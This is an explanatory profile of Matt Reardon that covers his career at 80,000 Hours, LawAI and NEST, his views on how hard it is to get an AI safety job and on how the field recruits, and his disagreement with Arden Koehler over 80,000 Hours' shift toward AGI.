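# Matt Reardon on AI safety careers and the strategy of effective altruism

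## Matt Reardon's career and the organisations he writes about

Matt Reardon is a former patent litigator who writes about effective altruism (EA) and careers in AI safety. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then acting on it. The term also refers to the community built around that project. AI safety is the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In 2026 Reardon co-founded the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), which coaches people who run EA groups at universities. Earlier he spent about three years at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. He announced his departure in October 2024 and has since criticised the organisation's direction.

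His opinions on AI safety careers are worth reading mostly because of the jobs he has held. He organised student groups, then advised people who wanted to enter the field, then recruited researchers for an institute that works on AI and the law. He is not a technical researcher. He posts as Mjreard on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, and once listed his own failings there. One was that he seeks out big-picture and social-science arguments because he finds them easy to follow, although he thinks it matters more whether the technical work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) makes sense. He is therefore a better source on how the field recruits than on which of its research will succeed.

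### Harvard and effective altruism

Reardon writes in *12 Theses on EA*, a post on his blog, that he became interested in EA in 2014 and got involved in the community in 2015. After earning a bachelor's degree in philosophy and economics, he went to Harvard Law School, where he ran the school's EA group and another for Harvard's graduate schools as a whole. The law school group, HLS Effective Altruism, lists extreme poverty and existential risks from emerging technologies among the problems its members want to confront. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

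An EA student club can cover both poverty and extinction because EA has no fixed cause. Its members compare problems and try to work out where effort does the most good, which they call cause prioritisation. They usually ask how large a problem is, how few people already work on it and how much progress more effort would bring.

In a rough calculation on the forum, Reardon, posting as Mjreard, estimated that about 500 million people were in dire straits and could realistically be helped by others. He then supposed that 500 trillion animals were in an equally bad position. On scale alone, the two groups would matter equally if one human counted for as much as a million animals. Reardon thought the animal figure was probably ten times too high without insects and several orders of magnitude too low with them. He added that animals are harder to help but that far fewer people try. He concluded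 that scale and neglect would settle the matter in favour of animals unless you valued an animal at around a millionth of a human. He admitted that other considerations, such as the stability of civilisation, might still favour helping people.

In *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon distinguishes EA from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most welfare, though calculations like this make the two look alike. Both aim at welfare, but EA lets people keep a large share of their time and money for themselves and forbids extreme trades such as killing ten people to save a thousand.

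When Reardon first encountered the movement, its members talked mainly about where to donate and about earning to give, which means taking well-paid work to donate much of the income. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, was central to this. Reardon's account, which he calls possibly naive, is that GiveWell so impressed the billionaire couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that they wanted its help giving away their fortune. He says Open Philanthropy, long EA's largest funder, grew out of that.

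The argument from there to AI starts with the claim that people who have not been born yet count too, and that there could be enormous numbers of them. The effects of most good deeds fade over time, but extinction is permanent, and Reardon has described it as one of very few things, perhaps the only one, whose effects would last through much of the future. In *12 Theses on EA*, he says hardware is approaching the capacity of the human brain, and that once that much computing power is "just lying around", many different actors could use it to build a dangerous kind of mind. Few people were working to prevent that when EA took it up, so by the movement's own test an extra person could make a large difference.

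Reardon gives an argument against this in the same post. If the minds that are easiest to build and maintain will win out whatever anyone does, nobody can steer the outcome, and an altruist would do better to give spare resources to people who need them now. One commenter replied that human choices about technology, norms and government help determine which minds are easiest to build. Much of the case for AI safety as a career depends on that reply being right.

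### Advising at 80,000 Hours

After law school Reardon worked as a patent litigator at the law firm Sidley Austin in Chicago. He left the law in 2021, when 80,000 Hours hired him and Alex Lawsen as advisers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022), the team held over 800 calls that year, the most in the organisation's ten-year history, and spoke to about half the people who applied. Reardon worked from the London office. (Another adviser, Matt Beard, is a former Canadian legislative staffer based in Washington, and readers sometimes need to keep the two apart.)

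The organisation is named after the number of hours in a career, based on working forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. It publishes a career guide and profiles of world problems, runs a podcast and a job board, and helps employers find candidates. Donors fund all of this, so it is free for users.

The one-on-one call starts with a ten-minute application. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, an automated system now helps sort applications, using criteria that staff drew from over 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand. Where staff are highly confident that the system matches their judgement, it can decide without further human review. Successful applicants answer written questions about their aims and options, then talk to an adviser by video about which problems matter most, which careers might address them and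 what to do next. The adviser may then introduce them to experts or hiring managers. Advisers don't usually edit CVs or rehearse interviews.

Mjreard estimated that each advisee took 2.25 hours of concentrated work, counting preparation, research, introductions and follow-up emails, and that a full-time adviser managed about 400 calls a year. That comes to 900 hours, roughly half a working year. Advisers spent the rest of their time following the job market, marketing the service and measuring its results.

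The results of 80,000 Hours' advice are hard to measure. The organisation reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their plans to something with higher impact. These figures reflect the advisees' own judgements, and a change of plans does not necessarily mean progress on a problem. In a question-and-answer session that Reardon's colleague Abigail Hoskin hosted on the forum, Arden Koehler, who led the organisation's website, wrote that effects on careers are hard to discover and often take years to appear.

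AI was already at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems when Reardon worked there, and most of the advising is now about it. In early 2022 the team invited people who took seriously "helping people as much as possible over the long term". The current application page adds an openness to the possibility of rapid AI progress and an interest in reducing the risks from AI. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a strategic shift. It would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Open position*, a 2026 job advertisement from 80,000 Hours, describes the calls as largely about AI safety, with biosecurity and nuclear risk among the topics that make up a smaller share.

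### From adviser to product manager

Reardon's job changed gradually. By the time of Hoskin's session, he was taking calls, specialising in law, government and policy, and also working on marketing and improving the service. A later forum profile lists his work as taking calls, finding new applicants, reviewing applications and public speaking. By the end he was a product manager on the advising team, responsible for the growth and quality of the whole service, according to *Matt Reardon*, his staff profile at his next employer, LawAI.

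During this period Reardon ran a referral scheme that offered $5,000 career grants to people who got others to apply for advising. When a commenter on the forum questioned the cost, Reardon replied that hiring managers often say their first choice for a role is 25% better than their second. If the role pays $100,000, he argued, one person who moves into it because of a call adds $25,000 of value in a year, half the scheme's $50,000 budget. He conceded that advising could claim only part of the credit for any such move, and that the scheme's value depended on whether referrals led to calls and calls led to career changes. At that point the scheme had about ten qualified referrers with two calls each, which was close to his worst case, and he took the blame for overestimating how many people he could reach.

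The larger blow to EA recruitment in these years came from outside 80,000 Hours, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been EA's most famous example of earning to give and one of its biggest funders, so critics asked whether the movement's ideas had encouraged him to gamble with other people's money. Many people with EA ties began to play them down, a habit Reardon has attacked ever since.

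### The Institute for Law & AI

Reardon explained why he was leaving 80,000 Hours in a farewell episode of its podcast *80k After Hours*, recorded in early October 2024. The episode came out on 1 April 2025, just after the strategic shift became public, but he had left months before that announcement. Staff were already discussing possible changes of strategy, but the reasons he gave were about his own work. He felt he had stopped growing in the role, and he wanted a harder job with results that outsiders could see, so that people would trust him with bigger projects. He also described a disagreement with his manager about the vision for the advising programme, and mostly blamed himself for handling the disagreement badly.

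His new employer was the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which does legal research on how to govern AI. Reardon expected to be its "in-house 80K", finding lawyers and law students who might be useful, bringing them together at events, and recruiting them into paid research fellowships lasting a season or a year. LawAI's profile describes the job similarly but adds outreach to other organisations.

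Reardon described what such lawyers do. Policy thinkers might propose that a developer must take certain precautions once its model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A lawyer reads the proposal as a hostile party would, looking for interpretations that defeat its purpose under existing law, and rewrites it until it produces the intended result. LawAI's subjects included the regulation of computing power, international agreements, AI systems that obey the law, and liability for harm.

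Reardon's example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the governor had vetoed shortly before the recording. He read the bill as mainly clarifying that developers would be liable if their models caused great harm. Opponents objected that anyone who causes harm already has to pay for it under ordinary law. Reardon worried that, because judges defer to lawmakers, a court might take the bill's failure as a sign that lawmakers wanted only close causal links to count. This could matter if a model passed through several hands before somebody misused it, and the court had to decide whether the original developer was too far removed from the damage.

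He did not think this would weigh heavily, since the legislature had passed the bill and a new bill could fix the problem. He also warned that he had been out of legal practice for more than three years. He described himself as the most conservative person at 80,000 Hours and is generally wary of adding rules to new technology. He made an exception for AI because he feared it could cause many billions or trillions of dollars in damage and that people might be unable to control it.

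### NEST, the blog and the podcasts

In *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon writes that he spent ten months at "a safety-oriented AI org", evidently LawAI, after 80,000 Hours. He then founded NEST, which doesn't recruit for any particular field, with Sarah Bluhm. She had worked on the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has long led support for student groups. In the announcement, Reardon writes that an EA group should help its members form their own views about the world's most important problems, and he contrasts this with groups that act as recruiting funnels. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, his 2026 essay on the project, he argues that EA's most energetic people increasingly concentrate on AI. He allows that they may be right to do so, but thinks it leaves a gap for a broader movement, and he adds that he is biased because building communities is the work that excites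 him.

The essay appeared on his Substack, From Matter, which carries most of his longer writing. He reposts some of it to the EA Forum under the name mjreard, which he also uses on X. He has spent a lot of time defending EA on X, and when the site had become an unpleasant place for effective altruists, the forum user jws named him in *jws s shortform* as one of the year's best posters outside the forum.

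Reardon began podcasting while working at 80,000 Hours. The organisation had started a second show for looser, more experimental material, which its *Introducing 80k After Hours* (2022) describes as a place for things that listeners to the main podcast might not want. Reardon used the show for a series of unscripted conversations with colleagues, eventually titled Off the Clock, and his farewell was the eighth episode.

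He now makes a similar show, Expected Volume, with Chana Messinger, who was head of video at 80,000 Hours when they launched it. They do it unpaid and in a personal capacity. When Reardon introduced the show on the forum, he complained that EA had become "over-professionalized". He said that whether people read a blog, hear a podcast or join a local group, somebody always ends by telling them to get a job in a particular field. He and Messinger ask listeners only to have an opinion and talk it over with someone.

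## Who should try to enter AI safety, and how hard it is

Telling people to get a job in AI safety is only useful if they can get one, and Reardon thinks most of them can't. He argues this in the eleventh of his *12 Theses on EA* (November 2025), which is about field-builders, the people who bring workers, money and organisations into an area such as AI safety. He writes that newcomers hear "we have the jobs" from 80,000 Hours, the research fellowships and the university groups, whatever those organisations intend. The newcomers then find that each role has 300 applicants, and some end up venting about it on the EA Forum.

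Appeals to join AI safety are easy to find. *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler*, a forum post, describes AI safety as a neglected field that needs people in software, research, operations and policy, and explains how to include it in a job search. A reader could easily take this to mean that jobs are available.

Reardon himself thinks there are "an unlimited number of jobs, but only for exceptional candidates". He doesn't explain in the thesis where these jobs would come from, but he gave a reason a year earlier, in his farewell episode for 80,000 Hours. Advisees often asked him whether to earn to give or to do "direct work", meaning a job on the problem itself. He often told the really ambitious ones that direct work is better, because people with far more money than they could ever earn will notice an excellent project and fund it. His example was GiveWell. He thought its founders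 would have done far less good by rising nearly to the top of the hedge fund Bridgewater than Open Philanthropy can do now. If he's right, there are more jobs than a list of vacancies shows, because someone good enough can create one.

He wants field-builders to be open about this early on. He thinks they avoid it partly because it sounds harsh and partly because they get credit for each person who lands a job, while nobody counts the people who feel they wasted their time. A recruiter therefore looks worse for putting off a future star, but not for encouraging fifty people who have no chance. Reardon believes listeners can accept that some jobs need extraordinary talent and that a recruiter who barely knows them can't tell whether they have it. The recruiter's job is then to make the problems interesting enough that people explore them despite knowing the odds.

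### What one chance in 300 means

Reardon gives no source for the 300-to-1 ratio, and he applies it to EA jobs generally. The following illustration is not his. If every applicant had a 1-in-300 chance at every job, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one offer from 20 applications would be 1 − (299/300)^20, or about 6.5%. An even chance would take 208 applications.

But Reardon claims that applicants differ enormously, and if they do, hardly anyone has the average chance. Suppose an employer would seriously consider only ten of the 300, each with a 10% chance of an offer, and the other 290 have no chance. That still averages one offer per 300 applicants. Over 20 applications, though, each of the ten has an 88% chance of at least one offer and everybody else has none, so the 6.5% figure applies to neither group.

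So an applicant mostly needs to find out which group they are in, and applying is one of the few ways to do it. On the same made-up numbers, someone who starts out thinking they have a 50% chance of being in the stronger group should lower that to about 26% after ten rejections and 11% after twenty. Real rejections are somewhat weaker evidence, because employers all look at the same CV and may share the same blind spots. An adviser in Hoskin's *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* suggested a similar rule of thumb, that applicants shouldn't conclude much until ten employers have turned them down without an interview, though the adviser called the number somewhat arbitrary. For applicants who keep getting rejected after that, the adviser suggested building up skills in industry first.

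The odds of getting into a training programme look better than 1 in 300, but competition has grown quickly. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's (Harvard College admits roughly one applicant in 25). In Hoskin's older session, a forum user described fellowships with 500% to 3,000% more applicants than places, or between 6 and 31 people for each place. A fellowship usually comes before a job, so these figures can't confirm Reardon's ratio, but they are consistent with his picture of a long queue.

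### Why advisers aim at the most talented

Reardon, posting as Mjreard, has explained on the forum why advisers encourage people despite these odds. An exceptionally talented person who follows advice meant for the average person loses far more than an average person who follows advice meant for the exceptional. People both overestimate and underestimate their own ability, and the more an adviser qualifies the advice, the less of it people take in. So advisers encourage everyone to be ambitious and accept that many will try and fail.

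Whether ambitious advice is worth giving depends on numbers Reardon doesn't provide. Let p be the share of listeners who are exceptional, L the good lost when one of them follows cautious advice, and C the harm to anyone else who tries and fails. Ambitious advice does more good than cautious advice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. If one listener in 300 is exceptional, L has to be more than 299 times C. Someone who thinks a single outstanding researcher could noticeably reduce the risk of catastrophe will find that easy to accept. But the applicants who fail bear the harm, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to take the risk. That is a good argument for the early warning Reardon asks for.

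However, that warning is in tension with his remark about caveats. If caveats stop advice from getting through, telling people they will probably fail might do the same. He could reply that one blunt sentence about the odds is different from a page of hedging. But people who underrate themselves may be the first to leave when they hear it, and some of them will be people he wants to keep.

When a commenter suggested that talented people can sort good advice from bad, Mjreard agreed only in part. He thinks a smart person who gets advice that doesn't apply to them may stop listening to the adviser altogether, so advisers shouldn't use their few chances on less valuable advice.

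How much people lose by failing also depends on the path they take. An adviser in Hoskin's session argued that people who learn machine learning and never get a safety job can still advise policymakers, move into information security or earn to give. The adviser conceded that a shortage of mentors makes it less valuable for one more person to try to enter technical AI safety, although it's often still worth trying for people who suit the work. This is a problem for the idea of unlimited jobs, because even very able newcomers need training and the people who could train them are already busy. The adviser thought the shortage was much milder for people who come through academia or software engineering, or who work on governance.

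In the farewell episode, Arden Koehler asked Reardon whether he would tell every talented, thoughtful altruist to go for direct work. Reardon, who had spent three years advising other people, said there was "quite a high bar" and that he wasn't sure he cleared it himself. He said his record was mixed, and he took that as a reason to aim for the larger success and risk failing.

### Whether employers can recognise exceptional people

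Several replies to *12 Theses on EA* challenge the word "exceptional". One commenter works in a demanding part of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The commenter wrote that only one person in ten or twenty really gets it, even among people who already understand related subjects, and that nobody can predict who will. The commenter knows no better method than giving time to anyone who wants to try. Good sports coaches say that becoming a great player is very hard but that someone who keeps showing up and working might make it. The commenter thought Reardon's version sounded more like "be elite or give up", which clashed with Reardon's fondness for comparing EA to sport.

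The two agree that success is rare and hard to predict, but they disagree about what a recruiter should do as a result. If effort and coaching help produce exceptional people, announcing that the jobs are only for exceptional people could leave the field with fewer of them. Reardon's advice to make the problems worth exploring leaves some room for people to grow, but he says little about who will coach them.

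A different commenter pointed out that people disagree about what "exceptional" means and that their guesses about it are often poor predictors. Employers are also very cautious because they are making a costly bet on one person for one role, not working out how each applicant could do the most good. Able people may therefore go without a job indefinitely because the right organisation doesn't exist yet, funding lags, or they never get a chance to prove themselves. Changing fashions matter too. People in AI safety were enthusiastic about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and then about evaluations (testing what a model can do), and someone who looked wrong for the interpretability phase might have been excellent at evaluations.

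People who know the hiring side report similar problems. Brennan W, who has recruited for EA organisations and wrote a master's thesis on how they hire, describes employers who say they can't find talent and talented people who say they can't find jobs, both in EA and well beyond it. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one person had heard of outsiders being told they were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. Another blamed organisations where staff with no recruitment expertise do the hiring because somebody has to.

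Some of the caution is sensible because employers often prefer one candidate they know to be very good to several who may be better but whose skills they can't check, according to the discussion of *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, a December 2025 forum post by an 80,000 Hours adviser. Candidates can make themselves easier to check by writing in public, earning credentials and getting to know experts who will vouch for them. But this favours insiders. In *Sudhanshu Kasewa's Quick takes*, a thread by one of Reardon's former colleagues, a forum user said that building that kind of reputation could take an extremely long time for someone the community doesn't already know.

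Reardon said much of this himself in 2024, when he told Koehler that hiring processes were "not super predictive" and that LawAI could have gone wrong in many ways when it ranked him first. He also said that a hire who turns out to be merely solid tends to stay, especially at a nonprofit, where there is no profit figure to show the mismatch. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the jobs go to people whom employers can recognise as exceptional. They are a smaller group than exceptional people as a whole, and a rejection is weaker evidence about an applicant's ability than the eleventh thesis might suggest.

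### 80,000 Hours' advice in 2026

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was much more encouraging when he spoke to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026). He said almost anyone can help the arrival of advanced AI go well. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations about the talent they most lacked, many named operations, which covers work such as management, accounting and hiring. Todd also saw large needs in communications, policy and government. He said people with no background in AI could get into such roles "in just a couple of months".

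His plan starts with eleven readings and an introductory course from BlueDot, which trains people for the field. After that you choose a path, ask people at your target organisations what would make you the best candidate in three months, apply widely, and produce a piece of work to show employers.

Part of the disagreement between Todd and Reardon is only apparent. Todd counts donating, correcting misconceptions and building political support for a pause as ways to help, and none of those requires an employer. On jobs, Todd was describing what is possible, while Reardon was describing what is likely. One person can move into operations in three months while hundreds of others fail to, and an organisation can receive many applications and still struggle to fill a post. Todd's suggestions about networking and producing visible work also fit the evidence that employers want skills they can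 check. Someone following his plan would still want to know how many people have tried it and how many of them found work.

Todd's range of roles exposes a weakness in Reardon's word "exceptional", which suggests a single scale with brilliant researchers at the top. Employers want different things. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS said, based on a survey of 31 leaders and hiring managers, mostly in technical AI safety, that recruiters should go after "amplifiers", roughly those who know enough research to manage and enlarge a team. An average researcher could be exceptional in that role.

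### Supporters before staff

In the third of his *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon argues that EA organisations should present themselves as looking for fans, by which he mainly means donors, rather than players, the people who do the work. Fans want the team to win and rarely ask what's in it for them. If organisations attract enough fans, he says, "the players recruit themselves", and people who never get picked remain fans instead of becoming disgruntled ex-applicants, as many do now.

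In his tenth thesis, Reardon recalls that members of the donation-centred EA he first knew felt equal however much they earned or gave. He thinks this produced a deep pool of people from which many leaders later came, and that EA, though larger now, does worse on talent for its size because it focuses on talent so single-mindedly. He says it's easier to persuade a fan to take a job than to turn a job seeker into both a fan and a star, and that approaching stars directly looks desperate to them and promises too much to everyone else.

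It's a plausible story, but the early success has other explanations. A small, strange movement attracts people who are unusually willing to act on an argument, and in the early years nearly every organisation still needed a founder. Reardon gives no figures that would separate these causes from the effect of the culture. Fandom can also put good people off. In Transformer, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared one kind of suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". An academic who wants to work on the safety of AI models may prefer to answer a job advert than to join a movement.

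Another difficulty is that turning supporters into staff can take years. Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, a field that needs people now can't wait for most new supporters to become staff. Reardon's approach makes more sense if there is a decade or more left, or alongside direct recruitment.

His elitism about jobs is also compatible with his first thesis, which calls for a big, pluralist EA, as long as belonging to EA doesn't depend on having one of those jobs. In that thesis, he warns that too narrow a consensus about what is best drives away people who would do valuable second- or third-best work, and that excessive demands drive away people who already agree. He wants a bar low enough that basically anyone who understands the project can feel they belong.

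In practice it's harder to keep them apart. If a group's most admired members are the ones who got the jobs, the rest will notice, whatever the official standard for membership. Donating used to give ordinary members something useful to do, and a fan club needs an equivalent. Reardon acknowledges that his ideas about breadth are hard to carry out. His attempt is NEST, which refuses to judge groups by job placements.

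### A shortage of people or of ideas

By 2026 Reardon had another reason to doubt the recruiting pitch. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, he writes that "we're still fundamentally bottlenecked on good ideas". He argues that filling jobs doesn't fix this, but that helping smart people develop their own models of the world might.

This is a change of emphasis from the farewell episode, where he worried that important organisations kept taking staff from one another, which led to hiring costs and lost experience. He wanted 80,000 Hours and similar groups to create an abundance of talent by finding people who weren't yet doing important work.

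The employer surveys that Todd cites don't settle the matter, because an organisation asked which kinds of talent it lacks will name one even if what the field lacks most is a good plan. Todd's example of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, is better evidence against Reardon. Todd said METR had about 30 potentially high-value projects and enough staff for only one or two a quarter, so METR, at least, was short of people rather than ideas.

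On the other hand, the field keeps moving from one research fashion to another, which suggests that researchers are still unsure what is worth doing. Hiring more people to work on the current favourite won't help much if it's the wrong one. Reardon's claim is most convincing for research and strategy, where a new idea can change what everyone else works on, and least convincing for organisations like METR that already know what they would do with more staff.

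### Law and policy

Reardon's work with lawyers has mostly taken the form of programmes and talks, with little written advice. The summer fellowship that LawAI advertised while he worked there combined supervised research with career planning and meetings with policymakers. At an undated event for EA NYC, held while he was an adviser, he was to present 80,000 Hours' four-step planning process and discuss how it applied to different skills and career stages. Georgia Tech's *AI and the Law With Matt Reardon* (2025) advertised a talk on international governance, especially export controls, followed by a long question session on careers in technology policy. In September 2026 he was due to speak to students at Princeton about careers in business, academia, government and nonprofits, according to Princeton University's *Welcome Talk on Socially Impactful Careers, with Guest Speaker Matt Reardon!*

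80,000 Hours' *Should you go to law school in the US* recommends a law degree mainly as a route into policy and government, especially for people who eventually want senior roles. It is less positive about the large private firms where many graduates end up. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), most US government roles require citizenship and many require a security clearance, but many need less technical skill than applicants expect. Clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more.

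Lawyers in AI safety disagree about what the field lacks. *What lawyers can do for AI safety* argues that the bottleneck is political will, which lawyers can help build because they have access to legislators, judges and the media. *Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher* argues that too few people have the training to put AI policy into legal practice. The second need is closer to the drafting work Reardon described at LawAI.

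### After getting the job

Reardon's most concrete career advice is for people already working in the field, and comes from his own difficulties with his manager at 80,000 Hours. In the farewell episode, he recommended putting your own ideas aside for roughly the first year to eighteen months and carrying out your manager's vision as well as you can. That way, you learn how the manager thinks, you get more done, and people listen when you later disagree.

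Reardon thought this was risky because people become what they act like every day, so a new employee could absorb the manager's views without deciding to. He suggested setting aside a day each month or quarter to write down how you would run things yourself. Koehler found this oddly uncooperative. She said a good manager would want to read those notes and argue about them, and Reardon agreed that the ideal version would include the manager.

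## The dispute over 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI

Reardon and Koehler had a more serious disagreement over 80,000 Hours' strategic shift. AI had been the organisation's top priority since 2016, but until the shift it had kept covering pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming and other problems as well. In its March 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours said it was plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It thought that the risks were large, that people had done fairly little to reduce them, and that there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled.

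80,000 Hours would keep its older articles and podcasts online but might promote them less. It would publish almost nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI, and its job board would still list other work but apply a stricter standard to it. Staff would choose projects by how much they helped AI go better. Biosecurity could still qualify where AI made engineered pandemics more likely. The change was smaller for the advisers, who already gave priority to people interested in AI, than for the podcast, which had covered many subjects.

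80,000 Hours called the shift a bet that might fail. It said it would do less EA community building and hardly any research on careers outside AI, and it expected those areas to become more neglected as a result. It pointed readers to other organisations, including Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, and said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

One early commenter liked the new direction but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it, so that the broader service could keep the 80,000 Hours name. The commenter argued that smaller groups would struggle to reproduce thirteen years of trust, search rankings and name recognition. They added that if AGI really was five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member replied that a second website was still possible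 but wouldn't settle how existing staff should spend their time, and that the current site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was.

Other commenters thought the shift might backfire even for AI safety, because many people had joined EA for its work on malaria nets and come round to AI later. One cited earlier analyses suggesting that about 60% of longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future, had previously prioritised a different cause. So the indirect route was common, although the figure doesn't show how many of those people would have reached AI without it. An 80,000 Hours staff member admitted to worrying that EA would lose newcomers but thought the loss was worth accepting.

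### "The Soul of EA is in Trouble"

In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, published in May 2025, Reardon worries about what will happen to people who stop asking whether another cause matters more than AI, though he doesn't argue that one does. He begins by observing that many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. They have a practical reason, since it's easier to build large organisations and political alliances without a niche moral philosophy attached.

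Reardon thinks this is often the right decision. He counts it as one of EA's insights that insisting on pure motives can cost too much in results, and he doesn't think everyone in AI safety has to advertise where their ideas came from. (He is much less forgiving of people who disparage EA, which is a separate quarrel.)

Reardon objects that "AI safety" covers work of very different value. He cares about how good the long-run future will be, and by that measure making AI less racist or preventing petty scams achieves little. An organisation could avoid the ambiguity by saying that it wants to stop AI from killing everyone, but he notices that the more successful ones are reluctant to say this in case it deters talented recruits. He also doubts that avoiding extinction is enough of a guide. Somebody may eventually have to decide what kind of future to aim for, and recruits who have never thought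 about ethics will be badly prepared for that.

His example is BlueDot, whose introductory course Todd recommends to newcomers. According to Reardon, the course's most digestible summary of AI risks covered discrimination, copyright infringement, worker exploitation, privacy, weaker social connections and malfunctioning self-driving cars before it got to what he calls "real risks". He wouldn't have minded so much if participants had then compared how serious these risks were. But several times he met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern at all. In a footnote, he says that he singled out BlueDot because its material is public and that he has seen worse from other groups.

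The order of topics in one reading is weak evidence about a whole course, and Reardon doesn't say how many graduates he met or when they took the course. Still, if he understood them correctly, a capable person could go through a standard introduction to the field and miss the problem that led EA to take it up.

Recruiters might reply that such people will learn what matters once they are in the job. Reardon sees organisations making a similar gamble. They work on lower-stakes questions to gain conventional credibility, and plan to use their influence when clearer ways to reduce existential risk appear. He concedes that this approach is attracting better staff and connections, and agrees that few policy ideas are ready to promote now.

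He fears that when the time comes to use their influence, they will no longer want to. He compares them to a politician who starts out as an idealist, compromises for years to keep allies, and just before retiring votes for another $5 trillion of debt so as not to let the team down. He writes that it's easier to become the mask you wear than to keep reminding yourself that it's a mask. Competition makes it harder to keep the original goal in mind, because anyone who stops to reflect may fall behind. Colleagues hired for their skills and connections may also refuse to back an unpopular step that the goal requires.

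A forum commenter suggested three ways this could happen. An organisation might keep its goal but never decide it had enough influence to act, and so miss its chance. Its values might drift as new hires changed the culture and the staff most worried about existential risk left. Or its people might seek status, which EA gives to those who reduce existential risk but the wider world gives to those with impressive products or positions on fashionable issues. The commenter guessed that status was the most common cause. Reardon thought all three were happening and reinforcing one another. Each would need a different remedy. A deadline for using its influence might help an organisation that keeps putting it off, but not one whose staff no longer care about the goal.

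Reardon's remedy is to keep returning to first principles. He suggests that people who believe their AI project does the most good should regularly look at the horrors of factory farming, which are real and certain, and explain why their project matters more. He expects this to expose vague reasoning. A project to lighten the regulatory burden on "downstream developers", the companies that build on other companies' models, would be hard to defend in that comparison.

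He also describes a retreat held by a former EA group that had adopted a neutral name. Three or four of the about 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, but he would have expected around 70%. A short talk on earning to give drew polite nods and beginners' questions, such as whether this was the government's job, and mildly offended a few people. Reardon labels the story as fictionalised, so the numbers illustrate what he thinks has changed but aren't evidence of it.

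A reader of the essay objected that veganism is one of the least cost-effective ways to do good, and that EA had been appealing because it was willing to say when popular good deeds weren't cost-effective. That is a good reason not to judge a retreat by what people eat, but it doesn't affect the comparison with factory farming, which is about the size of the problem.

Reardon doesn't think EA has reached a crisis. Most of the compromises so far seem reasonable to him, and he trusts effective altruists to handle them better than most people would. He also admits to the opposite fault, caring more about the idea of EA than about its impact. A critic could take this as evidence that he simply misses the old community. Mjreard once told another forum user with similar misgivings that other people might just disagree about what was most impactful, and that it was better to debate specific interventions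 than "general vibes". By that standard, the BlueDot example is one of the stronger parts of his essay and the retreat is the weakest.

### Koehler's reply

Reardon called the shift perhaps the clearest sign of the trend. He had always seen 80,000 Hours as helping people compare causes, which he regards as the core of EA, and he thought it was now effectively declaring the comparison finished.

He considered the defence that 80,000 Hours was only being more honest, because EA programmes had long measured their success mainly by career changes into AI. He thought this assumed what it needed to prove. If the programmes really wanted people to do the most good, their successes also included people whose talent and drive made animal welfare the better choice, and newcomers who found a mistake in the case for AI.

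Koehler replied on the forum that she shared several of his worries but that he had misdescribed the shift. She argued that every organisation has to aim at a proxy more specific than "the good". 80,000 Hours had previously aimed at career changes in a range of causes and now aimed at getting people to help AGI go well. She said it had chosen both targets by asking what would do the most good.

She supported this with examples from inside the organisation. Her team wanted readers to be more aware of what AI might do and to move into better career positions, but also to pick up what she called an EA mindset. This meant counting everyone's interests impartially, paying attention to scale and asking what difference one more person's effort would make. She expected teaching this to complicate the site and lose some readers, but thought it was worth it because people might otherwise jump into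 any job with "AI safety" in the name.

Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had also spent several weeks helping work out which problems within AI most needed more people. The candidates included catastrophic misalignment, AI-assisted coups, and the rights and welfare of digital minds. Koehler agreed with Reardon that what people did under the heading of AI safety mattered enormously, and said that the analysis was not finished.

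Reardon accepted that the decision was hard. He saw the central question as whether to emphasise the process, which is EA, or the conclusion, which is making AGI go well. He thought the whole field was rushing to emphasise the conclusion, and that 80,000 Hours joining in was especially harmful because it had been the model of an organisation that talked about process. He asked who was left to do that, and said he was pessimistic that even Koehler could do both.

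Koehler's reply answers the charge that 80,000 Hours had stopped thinking, but her two proxies offer readers different things. Under the old strategy, someone who worked through the comparison and decided that animals mattered more could get new research and advice on acting on that decision, whereas under the new one they mostly get an archive. Bowerman's comparisons were all between problems within AI, so they wouldn't reveal a mistake in putting AI first. They also took place among staff, while Reardon was asking what newcomers would learn.

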